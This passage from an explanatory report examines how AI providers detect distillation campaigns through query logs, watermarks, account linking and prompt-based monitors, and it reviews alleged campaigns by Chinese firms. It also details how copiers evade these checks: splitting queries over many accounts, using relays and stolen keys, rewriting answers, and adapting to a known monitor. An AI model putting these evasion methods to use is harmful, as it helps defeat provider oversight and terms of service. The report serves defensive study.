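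The provider can also use its logs to work out which accounts belong together, with considerable help from payment details, network addresses and timing. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) focuses on timing. When a program spreads requests over a list of API keys, keys close together on the list tend to be in use at the same time, and the total number in use stays unusually steady.

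Linking accounts also makes later tests of the suspect model much stronger. Suppose the firm spreads its 60,000 answers evenly over 500 accounts, so that each receives 120 and contributes about 100 to the training set. A provider that has found only one account still has a d of 0.83, but z is just 1.8 because it has so few answers. With eight linked accounts z passes 5, and with all 500 it returns to 41. This split is not extreme, since one provider reported more than 16 million exchanges over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of under 700 each.

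To establish whether a suspect model was trained on its answers, the provider needs access to that model. The data it has determines what it can conclude. Sander and colleagues distinguish two null hypotheses: that the suspect model was not trained on a given set of answers, and that it was not trained on any output of the source model. With a supervised detector, the provider can reject the first and conclude that the suspect model learned from the answers sent to a particular account. With an unsupervised detector, it can usually reject only the second. This shows that the source model's text got into the training data, but the text might have come from a public website such as ShareGPT.

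Examining the suspect model ordinarily doesn't reveal who obtained the answers. To find out, the provider needs either logs it can connect to a real person or company, or answers marked differently for each customer. Sander and colleagues tried a watermark that encodes a binary message of 8, 16 or 32 bits, and partly recovered the message from text generated by the fine-tuned model. They suggest that such a message could identify the user who received the answers. Eight bits can distinguish only 256 users and 32 bits more than 4 billion, but longer messages were harder to recover. Even a perfectly recovered message would identify only an account. If that account belonged to a relay, which passes its own customers' requests to the source model, the provider would still have to find out which customer sent them.

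A provider may therefore know that someone trained a model on its answers without knowing who bought them. It may also watch a suspicious group of accounts for weeks without seeing the model they helped to train.

### What published tests assume

Pang and colleagues designed ModelShield for a provider that already has a suspect. The provider uses a hidden instruction to make the source model include certain words in its answers, and records those words for each query. Later it retrieves the suspect's query records, sends the same queries to the suspect model, and checks whether the recorded words appear unusually often in the answers. To support the assumption that a provider can retrieve these records, Pang and colleagues note that OpenAI keeps customers' conversations, and that it suspended ByteDance's account after the company used ChatGPT to train a competing model. This argument is reasonable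 when a company uses an account in its own name, but weak when the provider faces thousands of accounts under invented names.

Chen and Du likewise take their test questions from logs that the provider has already traced to the suspect's owner. They assume all of these questions were in the suspect's training data, and list this assumption as a limitation because it may be hard to establish in practice. They also assume the owner trained the suspect with the same procedure they used for their comparison models.

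Huang and colleagues' test, DistillTrace, works without query logs and is for models that handle images as well as text. It uses the fact that a source model usually gives higher probabilities to the outputs of a model distilled from it. The test compares results with reference models to avoid mistaking the effects of easy questions or shared training data for copying. The detector has to supply questions on the kind of task the stealer wanted to copy, because the resemblance is weaker on other tasks. Choosing the task is easy for a coding assistant, but a general-purpose model might need many separate sets of questions.

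Other tests were designed to detect stolen or misused weights, and they need no query records because there may have been no queries. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses full access to the source model to construct multiple-choice prompts that push it towards a particular wrong answer, then counts how often the suspect model gives the same letter. It tests the method mainly on modified copies of the source model, with one small experiment on a student trained on 2,472 of the source model's answers.

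In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) fine-tune the source model on private texts before anyone can steal it, then use the suspect model's token probabilities to check whether the suspect has memorised those texts. In *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) plant a secret token in the source model's embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. They then check the suspect's replies to prompts that contain the token.

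| Test or monitor | Query records | Access to the suspect model | What the detector must prepare | Designed to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Queries from all accounts, with no known links | None | A history of ordinary traffic | Accounts acting together |
| Sander and colleagues | Helpful but optional | Open or closed | A watermark in the source model's answers | Training on answers |
| Pang and colleagues | The suspect's own queries and answers | Closed | Watermark words, recorded for each query | Training on answers |
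| Chen and Du | Queries traced to the suspect's owner | Open, or single tokens | Comparison models trained with and without the source model's reasoning | Training on answers |
| Huang and colleagues | None | Closed | The source model's probabilities, reference models and suitable questions | Training on answers |
| Wu and colleagues | None | Closed | Secret prompts built from the source model's internals | Mostly copied weights |
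| Xu and colleagues | None | Open | A source model fine-tuned on private texts | Copied weights |
| Yang and colleagues | None | Closed | A secret token planted in the source model | Copied weights |

The last two tests would probably miss the firm's coding assistant. The firm started from a different base model, so it never had the source model's embedding layer, and programming answers are unlikely to contain the private texts. Wu and colleagues' experiment with a student model is more encouraging, but it covered only one student and short multiple-choice answers. A provider worried about sampled answers therefore can't choose a test just because it requires the least access.

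### An auditor without logs or keys

An outside auditor, such as a court's expert or a regulator, needs the provider's records to monitor live traffic or link accounts. When it tests the suspect model, it starts in the unsupervised setting. It can look for a secret watermark only if the provider shares the key or runs that part of the test. Yang and colleagues allow the detector to be a third-party inspector, but the inspector must still control the source model.

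The auditor can still query both models like any other customer. That may be enough for the kind of comparison Huang and colleagues propose, provided the API returns the probabilities the source model assigns to the suspect model's outputs. Unlike a competitor, the auditor may also have a legal route to the suspect model's weights or training records, and the training records could settle the question without any statistics.

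In Chen and Du's protocol, the provider gives the auditor the test questions, so the auditor has to know how the provider chose them. Suppose the provider scored all 100 million logged answers on an innocent model and handed over the 60,000 with the highest scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, all 60,000 would be more than three standard deviations above the average, and the innocent model would look guilty. The auditor can guard against this by having the provider fix the list before the provider has any access to the suspect model, or by checking that the list contains everything a particular account received.

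### What the stealer knows

The stealer knows its own accounts, its training data and both ratios. It usually doesn't know which of its accounts the provider has linked together, or whether the answers carry a watermark. Pang and colleagues want the watermark to disturb the answers as little as possible, partly so that attackers don't notice it.

The general method is hard to keep secret, since researchers publish their tests and providers announce some of their defences. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* reports that providers mention systems for spotting coordinated accounts without explaining how they work. But a stealer whose accounts keep getting banned can tell that something is exposing them. Knowing the detector in detail helps the stealer much more than knowing the general method. When Khilar designed a campaign against one of the monitors in the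 study, the detection rate fell from 80% to 31%.

Secret test prompts can also stop working after they are used. Wu and colleagues assume that the suspect's operator doesn't know their prompts before the test, but the test sends those prompts to the operator's service, where the operator can log them. In an experiment where half the prompts had leaked, further fine-tuning eventually removed the suspect model's response to the leaked prompts, but many of the others still worked. A detector that expects to test a model more than once should therefore hold some prompts back.

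A stealer that suspects a watermark may also rewrite the answers before training. *Watermark Basins* (2026), a study of watermark tests through an API, lists this rewriting among the things that weaken an audit. But rewriting doesn't prove that the stealer knew of a watermark, since a stealer may translate answers just to get training data in another language.

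## How anonymous accounts and varied IP addresses defeat an audit of queries

For each coding question the firm sends, the provider can store a log entry with six parts: the account, the network address, the time, a payment reference, the prompt and the answer. The prompt and answer may be missing, because some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no content. Here are three invented entries:

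| Account | Address | Time | Payment | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10:02 | Card 1 | Read a date from a text file | 40 lines of code |
| B | 1 | 10:03 | Card 2 | Merge two sorted lists | 25 lines of code |
| C | 2 | 10:03 | Card 3 | Find a loop in a network | 60 lines of code |

A and B may belong to two students on the same university network, or both may belong to the firm. C may belong to a stranger, or to the firm using a different connection.

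An account-by-account audit treats one party with three accounts as three customers. The auditor adds up each account's requests and investigates any account above a limit. If a suspect model turns up later, the auditor looks up what its developer's account received. Both steps depend on each party using only one account.

### What an account, an address and a payment identify

Using many accounts adds little to the firm's bill, because accounts are cheap and APIs charge by the token. Its 50,000 answers cost $630 whether it buys them through one account or 500. Banning accounts does little to change this. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that when it bans one account in such a network, another takes its place.

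An IP address identifies a connection, which may serve one person or thousands. Everyone in an office or a university may share one address, while one person's phone changes address between home and work. Khilar ran into this problem with a public collection of chatbot conversations that had no account names. The study treated each scrambled IP address as an account, which merges people who share a connection. A provider that sees 500 addresses therefore cannot conclude that it has 500 customers, and blocking one copier's address may cut off a whole campus.

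Payment details can point to the wrong party. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes networks of accounts that use stolen cards, as well as API keys stolen from legitimate companies. A request sent with a stolen key appears in the log under a customer who has a real payment record but had nothing to do with the request.

A relay separates the buyer from the provider more thoroughly. It holds the accounts, issues its own keys to customers and forwards their requests. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Team Cymru, which confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000. The 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. In one cluster, over 4,000 addresses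 in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays. The provider sees only the relay, so none of those addresses would appear in its log.

Most of this traffic may be unrelated to copying. Seventeen relays sent data straight to Anthropic's API, uploading 58 times as much as they downloaded. Team Cymru thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't confirm distillation because it couldn't read the prompts. Coding tools also upload far more than they download, because they resend long files and earlier conversation with every request.

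A relay may spread one customer's requests across many accounts and send many customers' requests through one account. In a case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic investigated what looked like a single account and found a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers behind it. In a separate case, a single network ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation requests with other customers' traffic.

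### Identities that nobody certifies

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proves a general result about this problem. The paper concerns peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store files or do calculations for one another without a central operator. Such a system may keep a file on three computers in case one fails or its owner cheats, but the extra copies give no protection if the three computers are really one machine under different names. Douceur calls the actual party an entity and the name that others see an identity. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents several identities.

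Someone who meets a new identity can ask a trusted agency about it, test it directly, or rely on what others say about it. Douceur examined what happens without a trusted agency.

Two identities can prove directly that they belong to different entities only by doing something that one entity could not do alone. For example, each might have to solve a hard puzzle within the same minute. An entity with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve 100 puzzles in that minute and pass as 100 participants. If the tests happen at different times, an entity can pass as any number of participants, because the same computer can solve the puzzles one after another.

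Having members vouch for newcomers also fails to keep out fake identities. If a system admits anyone for whom q existing members vouch, q dishonest members can vouch for as many invented identities as they like. Even one dishonest party with a weak computer can gain several identities if the honest members don't coordinate their tests. It presents a different identity to each group of q members in turn, and each group vouches for the identity it tested. With C honest members, the party gains C/q identities, rounded down. For example, it gains 100 identities when there are 1,000 honest members and q = 10.

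To prevent one party from posing as many, all participants would need nearly equal resources and would have to test every identity at the same moment. The number of participants required to vouch for an identity would also have to exceed the number of dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unattainable in a large system.

Unlike a peer-to-peer network, a provider runs the service and can certify its customers itself, for instance by demanding identity documents. Without such certification it has much the same problem as the network, because it admits accounts one at a time and one party can reuse the same resources to pass its checks repeatedly. Charging for tokens doesn't prevent this, because one company can pay the combined bill as well as 500 customers can.

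Providers also rely on what Douceur calls implicit certification. A network operator assigns the IP address, a bank issues the card and another company supplies the email account, but none of them promises to limit each person to one. Douceur warned that changing such a mechanism for unrelated reasons can undermine the security of systems that depend on it. The paper's example was a storage system that told computers apart partly by their IP addresses, at a time when engineers were proposing privacy features that would make those addresses less stable.

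Even reliable certification would not reveal who receives the answers if the account holder is a relay or a shell company.

### Requests per account

If an adversary splits its queries across anonymous accounts and IP addresses, every account may stay within its limits during the campaign. Afterwards, nobody can tell which of the logged answers the suspect model's owner received.

How busy each account looks is a matter of division:

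requests per account per day = total requests / (accounts × days)

If the firm collects its 60,000 answers over 30 days through 500 accounts, each account sends four requests a day. A limit low enough to catch these accounts would also flag a large share of honest customers.

Khilar tested monitors that judge each account separately, using the chatbot conversations. Fifty simulated copying accounts each sent about 33 queries a week, or about 1,640 in total, to match typical users in the same week. A per-account test raised false alarms in 5.3% of the periods without a copying campaign. Adding a campaign set off a new alarm in at most 1% of cases. Tests that examine many accounts together did considerably better.

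The campaigns that providers reported in 2026 had very different rates. For the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February, the daily rate depends on the duration, and Anthropic's Jacob Klein said only that this was weeks to months (Fox News, *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). The figures for Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and Moonshot's relayed traffic are from Anthropic's September report, and the OpenAI figures are from Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

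| Reported campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | Weeks to months | 22 if it lasted 30 days, 7 if 90 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 3,500 (at the peak) | About 90 days | About 480 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, processing of reasoning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
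| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | Under 6 |
| OpenAI's July case, two busiest days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 days | 2 |

The typical user in Khilar's data sent just under five queries a day. The accounts in Moonshot's relayed traffic sent about as many, and those in OpenAI's case sent fewer. Xiaomi's 13 requests a day are no more than a busy person might type. The comparison is rough because Khilar's data came from a consumer chatbot, whereas many API customers use programs to send their requests.

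Alibaba's alleged accounts were much busier. An account with 480 exchanges a day averages one every two minutes for 16 hours, and an account with 860 averages one every 100 seconds around the clock. No person types at that rate, but a coding agent or a company's customer-service software easily could send requests that often. A limit of 400 requests a day would probably catch many of those accounts and many legitimate businesses too.

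These averages are rough. The figure of 3,500 accounts covers Alibaba's busiest period, and Anthropic found nearly 5,000 accounts in just one of Alibaba's two main pools. If more than 3,500 accounts shared the 151 million exchanges, the average for each was lower than 480. Zhipu's average could be too low, because Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to the company over the same ten days. If the 273 accounts made all of them, each made about 1,100 a day.

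The February average is misleading in a different way. Moonshot made 3.4 million of that campaign's exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts. That is fewer than 1,000 accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, at least five times the average for the three companies together.

An account can also attract attention through the content of its prompts. In February, Anthropic described receiving variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, though each prompt looked harmless alone. Alibaba's software reportedly added the same instruction to every request. The users in OpenAI's case sent very little, but their prompts followed a recognisable pattern aimed at the model's hidden reasoning.

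Moonshot's relayed traffic was more ordinary because its volume per account was low and the requests were written by real customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Anthropic still found it. The table includes only campaigns that a provider found, and those that nobody detected may well have looked more ordinary.

### Searching the log afterwards

Suppose the firm starts selling its coding assistant and the provider suspects copying. The provider may still have all 60,000 answers in its log, but it cannot tell which answers went to the firm because no account is in the firm's name.

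Anonymous accounts and varied IP addresses undermine the tests that start from a list of the suspect's own queries. The alternative is to search all 100 million logged answers, for which the earlier calculation gave a z of only 1.

Finding the relay would help, though less than finding the firm. Say the firm bought its answers through a relay whose accounts received 3 million answers in all. The degree of supervision, d, is then 50,000 / 3,000,000, or 1.7%. The same calculation gives

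z = 0.2 × 50,000 / √3,000,000 ≈ 5.8

That would be strong evidence if the provider knew exactly how a model not trained on its outputs behaves. But 1.7% is just below the 2% at which Sander and colleagues' membership test stopped working, so the provider could not rely on it.

The firm could also explain a positive result by admitting that its training data contained some of the relay's traffic and saying that it had bought that data from someone else.

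### Answers bought from someone else

According to Anthropic's September report, some relay operators save the exchanges between their customers and Claude, often without the customers' knowledge, and sell them to AI developers. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors that had got them from such operators.

The buyer in that case needs no account with the provider. As with the ShareGPT dialogues, the logged queries can be traced only to the people who asked them or to the relay that passed them on. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this kind of copying as much harder to stop, because the questions came from legitimate users.

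Anthropic also accused MiniMax of setting up its own relay through a shell company. The relay sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax created the service to collect exchanges for training. The inference is plausible, but a reseller might also offer only American models because its customers cannot buy access to them directly.

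Two similar arrangements do leave accounts in the log. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models', and kept some for training. Xiaomi allegedly answered its customers with its own model first and replayed the conversations through Claude later. In both cases the provider could in principle trace the accounts to the copier, but it would have more trouble recognising the prompts as part of a campaign, since thousands of unrelated people wrote them for their own purposes. Khilar thinks that campaigns built on real users' requests may be invisible to any monitoring based only on queries.

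### What the accusations rest on

Anthropic could name the companies behind these campaigns, even though they used separate accounts, because it had information that connected the accounts. Its February post cites matching IP addresses, infrastructure, request metadata (the technical information sent along with a prompt) and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers there. In Moonshot's case, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans.

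A shared payment method connects two accounts quite directly, so it is stronger evidence than a match with a product roadmap, which could be a coincidence. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions but did not publish records that an outsider could check.

Anthropic's September report accuses seven companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic again claims high confidence but explains less about how it identified each one. A count of exchanges could not establish some of its claims, such as that Claude's reasoning helped to train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Anthropic may have learned such things from the prompts. It reports that Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal training infrastructure, and that SenseTime used Claude to write the distillation software and monitor training runs. When a company asks a model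 for help with copying it, the prompts give the provider evidence that a list of coding questions would not.

Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi "may have" offered a free trial of one of its models to collect conversations it could replay through Claude. Anthropic bases this on the timing, since most of the replaying began as the trial was ending.

The campaign Google alleged in February was smaller. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes over 100,000 prompts meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, only about twice as many as the invented firm sends. The wording of prompts can be decent evidence of their purpose, but it does not identify the sender. On the same day as Google's accusation, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese companies were using networks of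 unauthorised resellers to get round its controls.

OpenAI made a more specific accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Johnson, the activity began at a low level on 1 July, reached 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and involved 15,000 users by the time OpenAI stopped it on 28 July. OpenAI said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity.

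Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this and declined to share more, citing security. OpenAI was also unsure whether all the operators were connected. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot, and that it called the attempts "not necessarily successful". The 15,000 users are therefore suspicious accounts, and Moonshot may have controlled many or few of them.

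The US government has made the broadest accusation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns …* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. It describes requests spread over APIs, cloud companies, resellers and relays so that no single company sees the whole campaign. If so, agencies with information from several providers might know more than any one provider.

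However, the advisory mostly asserts its findings. It argues that distillation must be the core of these companies' work because the campaigns were so large and sophisticated, but size alone is weak evidence of how much a model gained. It also gets at least one date wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. DeepSeek could have used it for a later model, and the error does not disprove the rest of the advisory, but it gives readers some reason to be careful with details they have to take on trust.

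The advisory and Anthropic's report also differ on which Claude models Moonshot targeted. The agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In its account of Moonshot's campaign, published the same month, Anthropic names only its Opus models.

### Replies and criticism

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published the February allegations. In September, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story appeared in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Their silence is weak evidence, because a company facing possible sanctions has reasons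 to stay quiet whether or not the charge is true.

China's Commerce Ministry has been firmer, saying that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis" and threatening countermeasures if the United States acted to contain Chinese AI companies. In June, after Anthropic had accused Alibaba in a letter, the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in which Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, called distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Distillation is common, as Anthropic and the US agencies also say, but their complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service, which Tian's argument does not address.

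Another objection is that the American companies took other people's work first. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical public reaction to the February post. Commentators recalled that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. They also mentioned a separate case over its collection of Reddit posts. Computer Weekly adds a $3 billion suit against Anthropic by music publishers and 12 copyright cases against OpenAI. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own, but had received no answer by publication.

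One possible answer is that a customer who opens an account accepts a contract that forbids training a competing model, whereas people who wrote books and Reddit posts had no such contract with Anthropic. This answer is weaker against a company that bought transcripts without opening an account. The objection concerns fairness and has no bearing on whether particular accounts acted for particular companies.

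US officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported on 23 July that researchers saw no evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Moonshot denied the accusation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it was too soon to know if Moonshot had used OpenAI's models in this way.

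OpenAI's later disclosure doesn't settle that question. The campaign it described peaked on 24 and 25 July, when people were already arguing about K3's origins, so most of those 16,000 prompts came too late to have shaped the model.

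## What queries reveal when accounts cannot be linked

Suppose the firm spreads its 60,000 programming questions over 500 accounts, and nothing in the provider's payment or network records links the accounts. The provider still has every prompt. Each question looks harmless by itself, but together they may shift the mix of subjects in the provider's traffic, or make the prompts from the 500 accounts look unusually similar.

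*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark of defences, notes that a monitor that uses only prompts cannot draw on the source model's answers, the stealer's training procedure or the finished suspect model. But such a monitor can run before the suspect model exists, which gives the provider a chance to stop a campaign early.

### Monitors of single accounts

Early monitors examined one account at a time. Juuti and colleagues published a well-known one, PRADA, in 2019, when much of the research concerned image classifiers. PRADA measures the distance from each new query to the most similar earlier query from the same account. For an ordinary customer, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when they deviate too far from one. Attackers at the time often caused such deviations because they made new images by slightly altering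 old ones.

This assumption does not carry over to text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied PRADA's original rule to prompts, and it flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of copiers, which is no better than chance. SEAT, a 2021 monitor that looks for pairs of similar queries, flagged 14.3% of ordinary users and 15.0% of copiers.

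Splitting the queries across accounts also defeats monitors of this kind. According to Khilar, attackers who adapted to SEAT needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts, but that is a serious cost only where accounts are expensive. Khilar's own test, which examines each account separately, caught almost nothing once each simulated copying account sent no more queries than a typical user.

### Comparing a window of traffic with the past

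Liu and colleagues test a whole window of traffic at once, meaning a batch of queries that may come from one account, several accounts or the entire API. A sentence encoder, a small language model, turns each query into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The monitor then gives every pair of queries a similarity between 0 and 1 and compares the window with a reference batch of past traffic:

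MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the window and the reference contain the same mix of queries, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 between two ordinary queries, 0.50 between two of the stealer's queries, and 0.30 between one of each. A window containing only the stealer's queries then gives 0.50 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.20.

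Dilution weakens this signal quickly. If a fraction f of the window comes from the campaign, the expected MMD² is f² times its value for a pure campaign. At f = 5%, it falls from 0.20 to 0.0005. Random variation in MMD² shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the window, so if the campaign's share halves, the window must contain about four times as many queries for the campaign to stand out as clearly.

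The monitor compares pairs of ordinary batches 1,000 times and sets the threshold at the value that 95% of the comparisons fall below. It needs no examples of copying. The trial used 14 pairings of copiers' queries with ordinary ones, in windows of 1,500 queries. Liu and colleagues also adapted six other methods to the same embeddings and the same kind of threshold. Two of them appear here, one of which is Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far queries lie from the centre of ordinary traffic.

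| Campaign's share of the window | MMD | Mahalanobis distance | PRADA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

A 95% threshold would normally give about 5% false alarms. The observed rate was much lower, probably because the monitor averages each window's score over 20 reference batches, so the score varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. Window size mattered as much as the formula suggests. On five of the pairings, the monitor caught 1.2% of the 5% mixtures with windows of 100 queries and 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

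The firm's 60,000 questions are only 0.06% of the provider's 100 million logged queries, far less than 5%. By the rule above, the provider would need a window of about 10 million queries for the firm to stand out as clearly as a 5% campaign does in a window of 1,500. Even then, the shift would be so slight that an ordinary change in what people ask about could easily hide it.

Such changes hardly arose in this trial, because the ordinary windows came from the same collections as the reference batches. Khilar ran the MMD test on real conversations from successive weeks, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, and it raised a false alarm in 11.6% of the periods without a campaign. It detected a campaign of generated maths questions 60% of the time.

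The method also needs past traffic that contains no copying. When Liu and colleagues made copiers' queries 1% of the reference pool, detection of the 5% mixtures fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% contamination, the monitor flagged 62.7% of ordinary windows. US agencies date the Chinese campaigns back to at least late 2024, so a provider cannot assume that last year's traffic is clean.

### Finding accounts that shift together

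Khilar's monitor looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same way. It runs once a week on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with scrambled IP addresses used in place of accounts.

The monitor embeds every prompt, then summarises each account with a few hundred random probes. Each probe gives every prompt an arrow whose angle depends on the prompt's embedding, and the monitor adds up the account's arrows. The sum is long if the prompts stay on one subject, because the arrows point in similar directions, but the arrows mostly cancel if the prompts cover many subjects. The sums from all the probes form the account's fingerprint.

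Some subjects are always popular, so the monitor subtracts the fingerprint that the same number of typical prompts from the previous four weeks would have produced, then scales the difference by its normal variation. If an account asks about the same subjects as everyone else did in those weeks, only random noise remains.

The monitor next looks for accounts whose remaining differences point the same way. Suppose a fingerprint has only two numbers. A chemistry student's account differs from normal by (0, 10), and two of the firm's accounts differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1). To compare two accounts, the monitor multiplies their differences position by position and adds the results. This gives 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8 for the firm's two accounts, and 100 for the student's account compared with itself.

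These products form a table with one row and one column per account. The monitor computes the table's leading eigenvector, which is the strongest pattern in it. In this example, almost all of the eigenvector's weight is on the student, who is acting alone but departs furthest from normal.

Khilar's most robust version corrects this by deleting each account's comparison with itself and scaling every difference to the same length, a correction Khilar calls hollowing. The firm's two accounts now score 0.8 with each other, while the student scores about 0.3 with one and −0.3 with the other, so the firm's pair is now the strongest pattern. If half the firm's prompts were ordinary, its differences would shrink to about (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), but their directions and the score of 0.8 would stay the same. Real prompts add noise to the directions, so the protection is only partial.

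The monitor gives the selected group a score that compares how concentrated its prompts are on a broad subject with how many near-duplicates they contain. Khilar expected this to work because a training set covers its subject without much repetition, whereas ordinary groups often paste the same text. The experiments did not support this explanation. Using four rephrasings of each problem reduced detection only from 88% to 80%, and the monitor caught human-written questions from GSM8K, a school maths test, more often than generated ones (94% against 79%). The monitor responds to a group whose prompts shift together towards a subject ordinary users rarely ask about, whatever the reason for the shift.

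Finally, the monitor compares the score with a threshold based on whole past weeks, usually the value that 99% of past scores stayed below. It scores each past week the same way as the current one, including the comparison with the four weeks before it. These should be real weeks, because creating artificial ones by shuffling prompts or accounts breaks up the ordinary groups that the monitor should not flag. The threshold also needs updating, since scores exceeded thresholds from the early weeks in 12% of later weeks, against a target of 1%.

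### Ordinary users also move together

Hundreds of students may ask about the same problems before a deadline. A company may send almost identical requests from several accounts because they run the same script. A monitor that searches for the group that looks most coordinated will always find one, so it can detect a campaign only if the campaign looks more coordinated than any ordinary group.

Khilar calls this hurdle the benign-coordination barrier. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the barrier is the score that the most distinctive group of ordinary users stays below in 99% of weeks. It depends only on ordinary traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign. In a simulation with 100 accounts, adding one tight group of ten ordinary users cut detection from 100% to zero. Such groups had concentration scores of 83 to 159, compared with 26 to 30 for the simulated campaigns.

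The worst case for the provider is an ordinary group that behaves exactly like the campaign. If such a group appears in a week with probability π, independently of the other traffic, and α is the false-alarm rate, then

power ≤ α / π

Suppose α is 1% and π is 20%. In 100 weeks without a campaign, the monitor can fire only about once, and about 20 of those weeks contain the lookalike group. Even if the one alarm falls in one of those 20 weeks, the monitor fires on such a group only 1 time in 20. Because it cannot distinguish the campaign from the group, its power is at most 5%. More computing power would not help; the monitor would need evidence that differs between the two.

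When the campaign differs slightly from ordinary groups, patience helps. If the weeks are independent and the campaign continues unchanged, the best possible procedure needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D weeks

where

D = Σ P₁(s) ln(P₁(s) / P₀(s))

The sum runs over the possible weekly scores s. P₁(s) is the probability of score s when the campaign is running, and P₀(s) is its probability otherwise. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also used in the training loss, applied here to the monitor's scores. It is zero if the campaign leaves the scores unchanged.

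Suppose the weekly score is either "alarm" or "no alarm", with alarms in 1% of ordinary weeks. If the campaign raises the alarm rate to 50%, D is 1.61 and detection takes about 3 weeks. At 10%, D is 0.144 and detection takes about 32 weeks. At 5%, D is 0.041 and it takes about 112 weeks. The firm needs only 30 days to collect all its answers.

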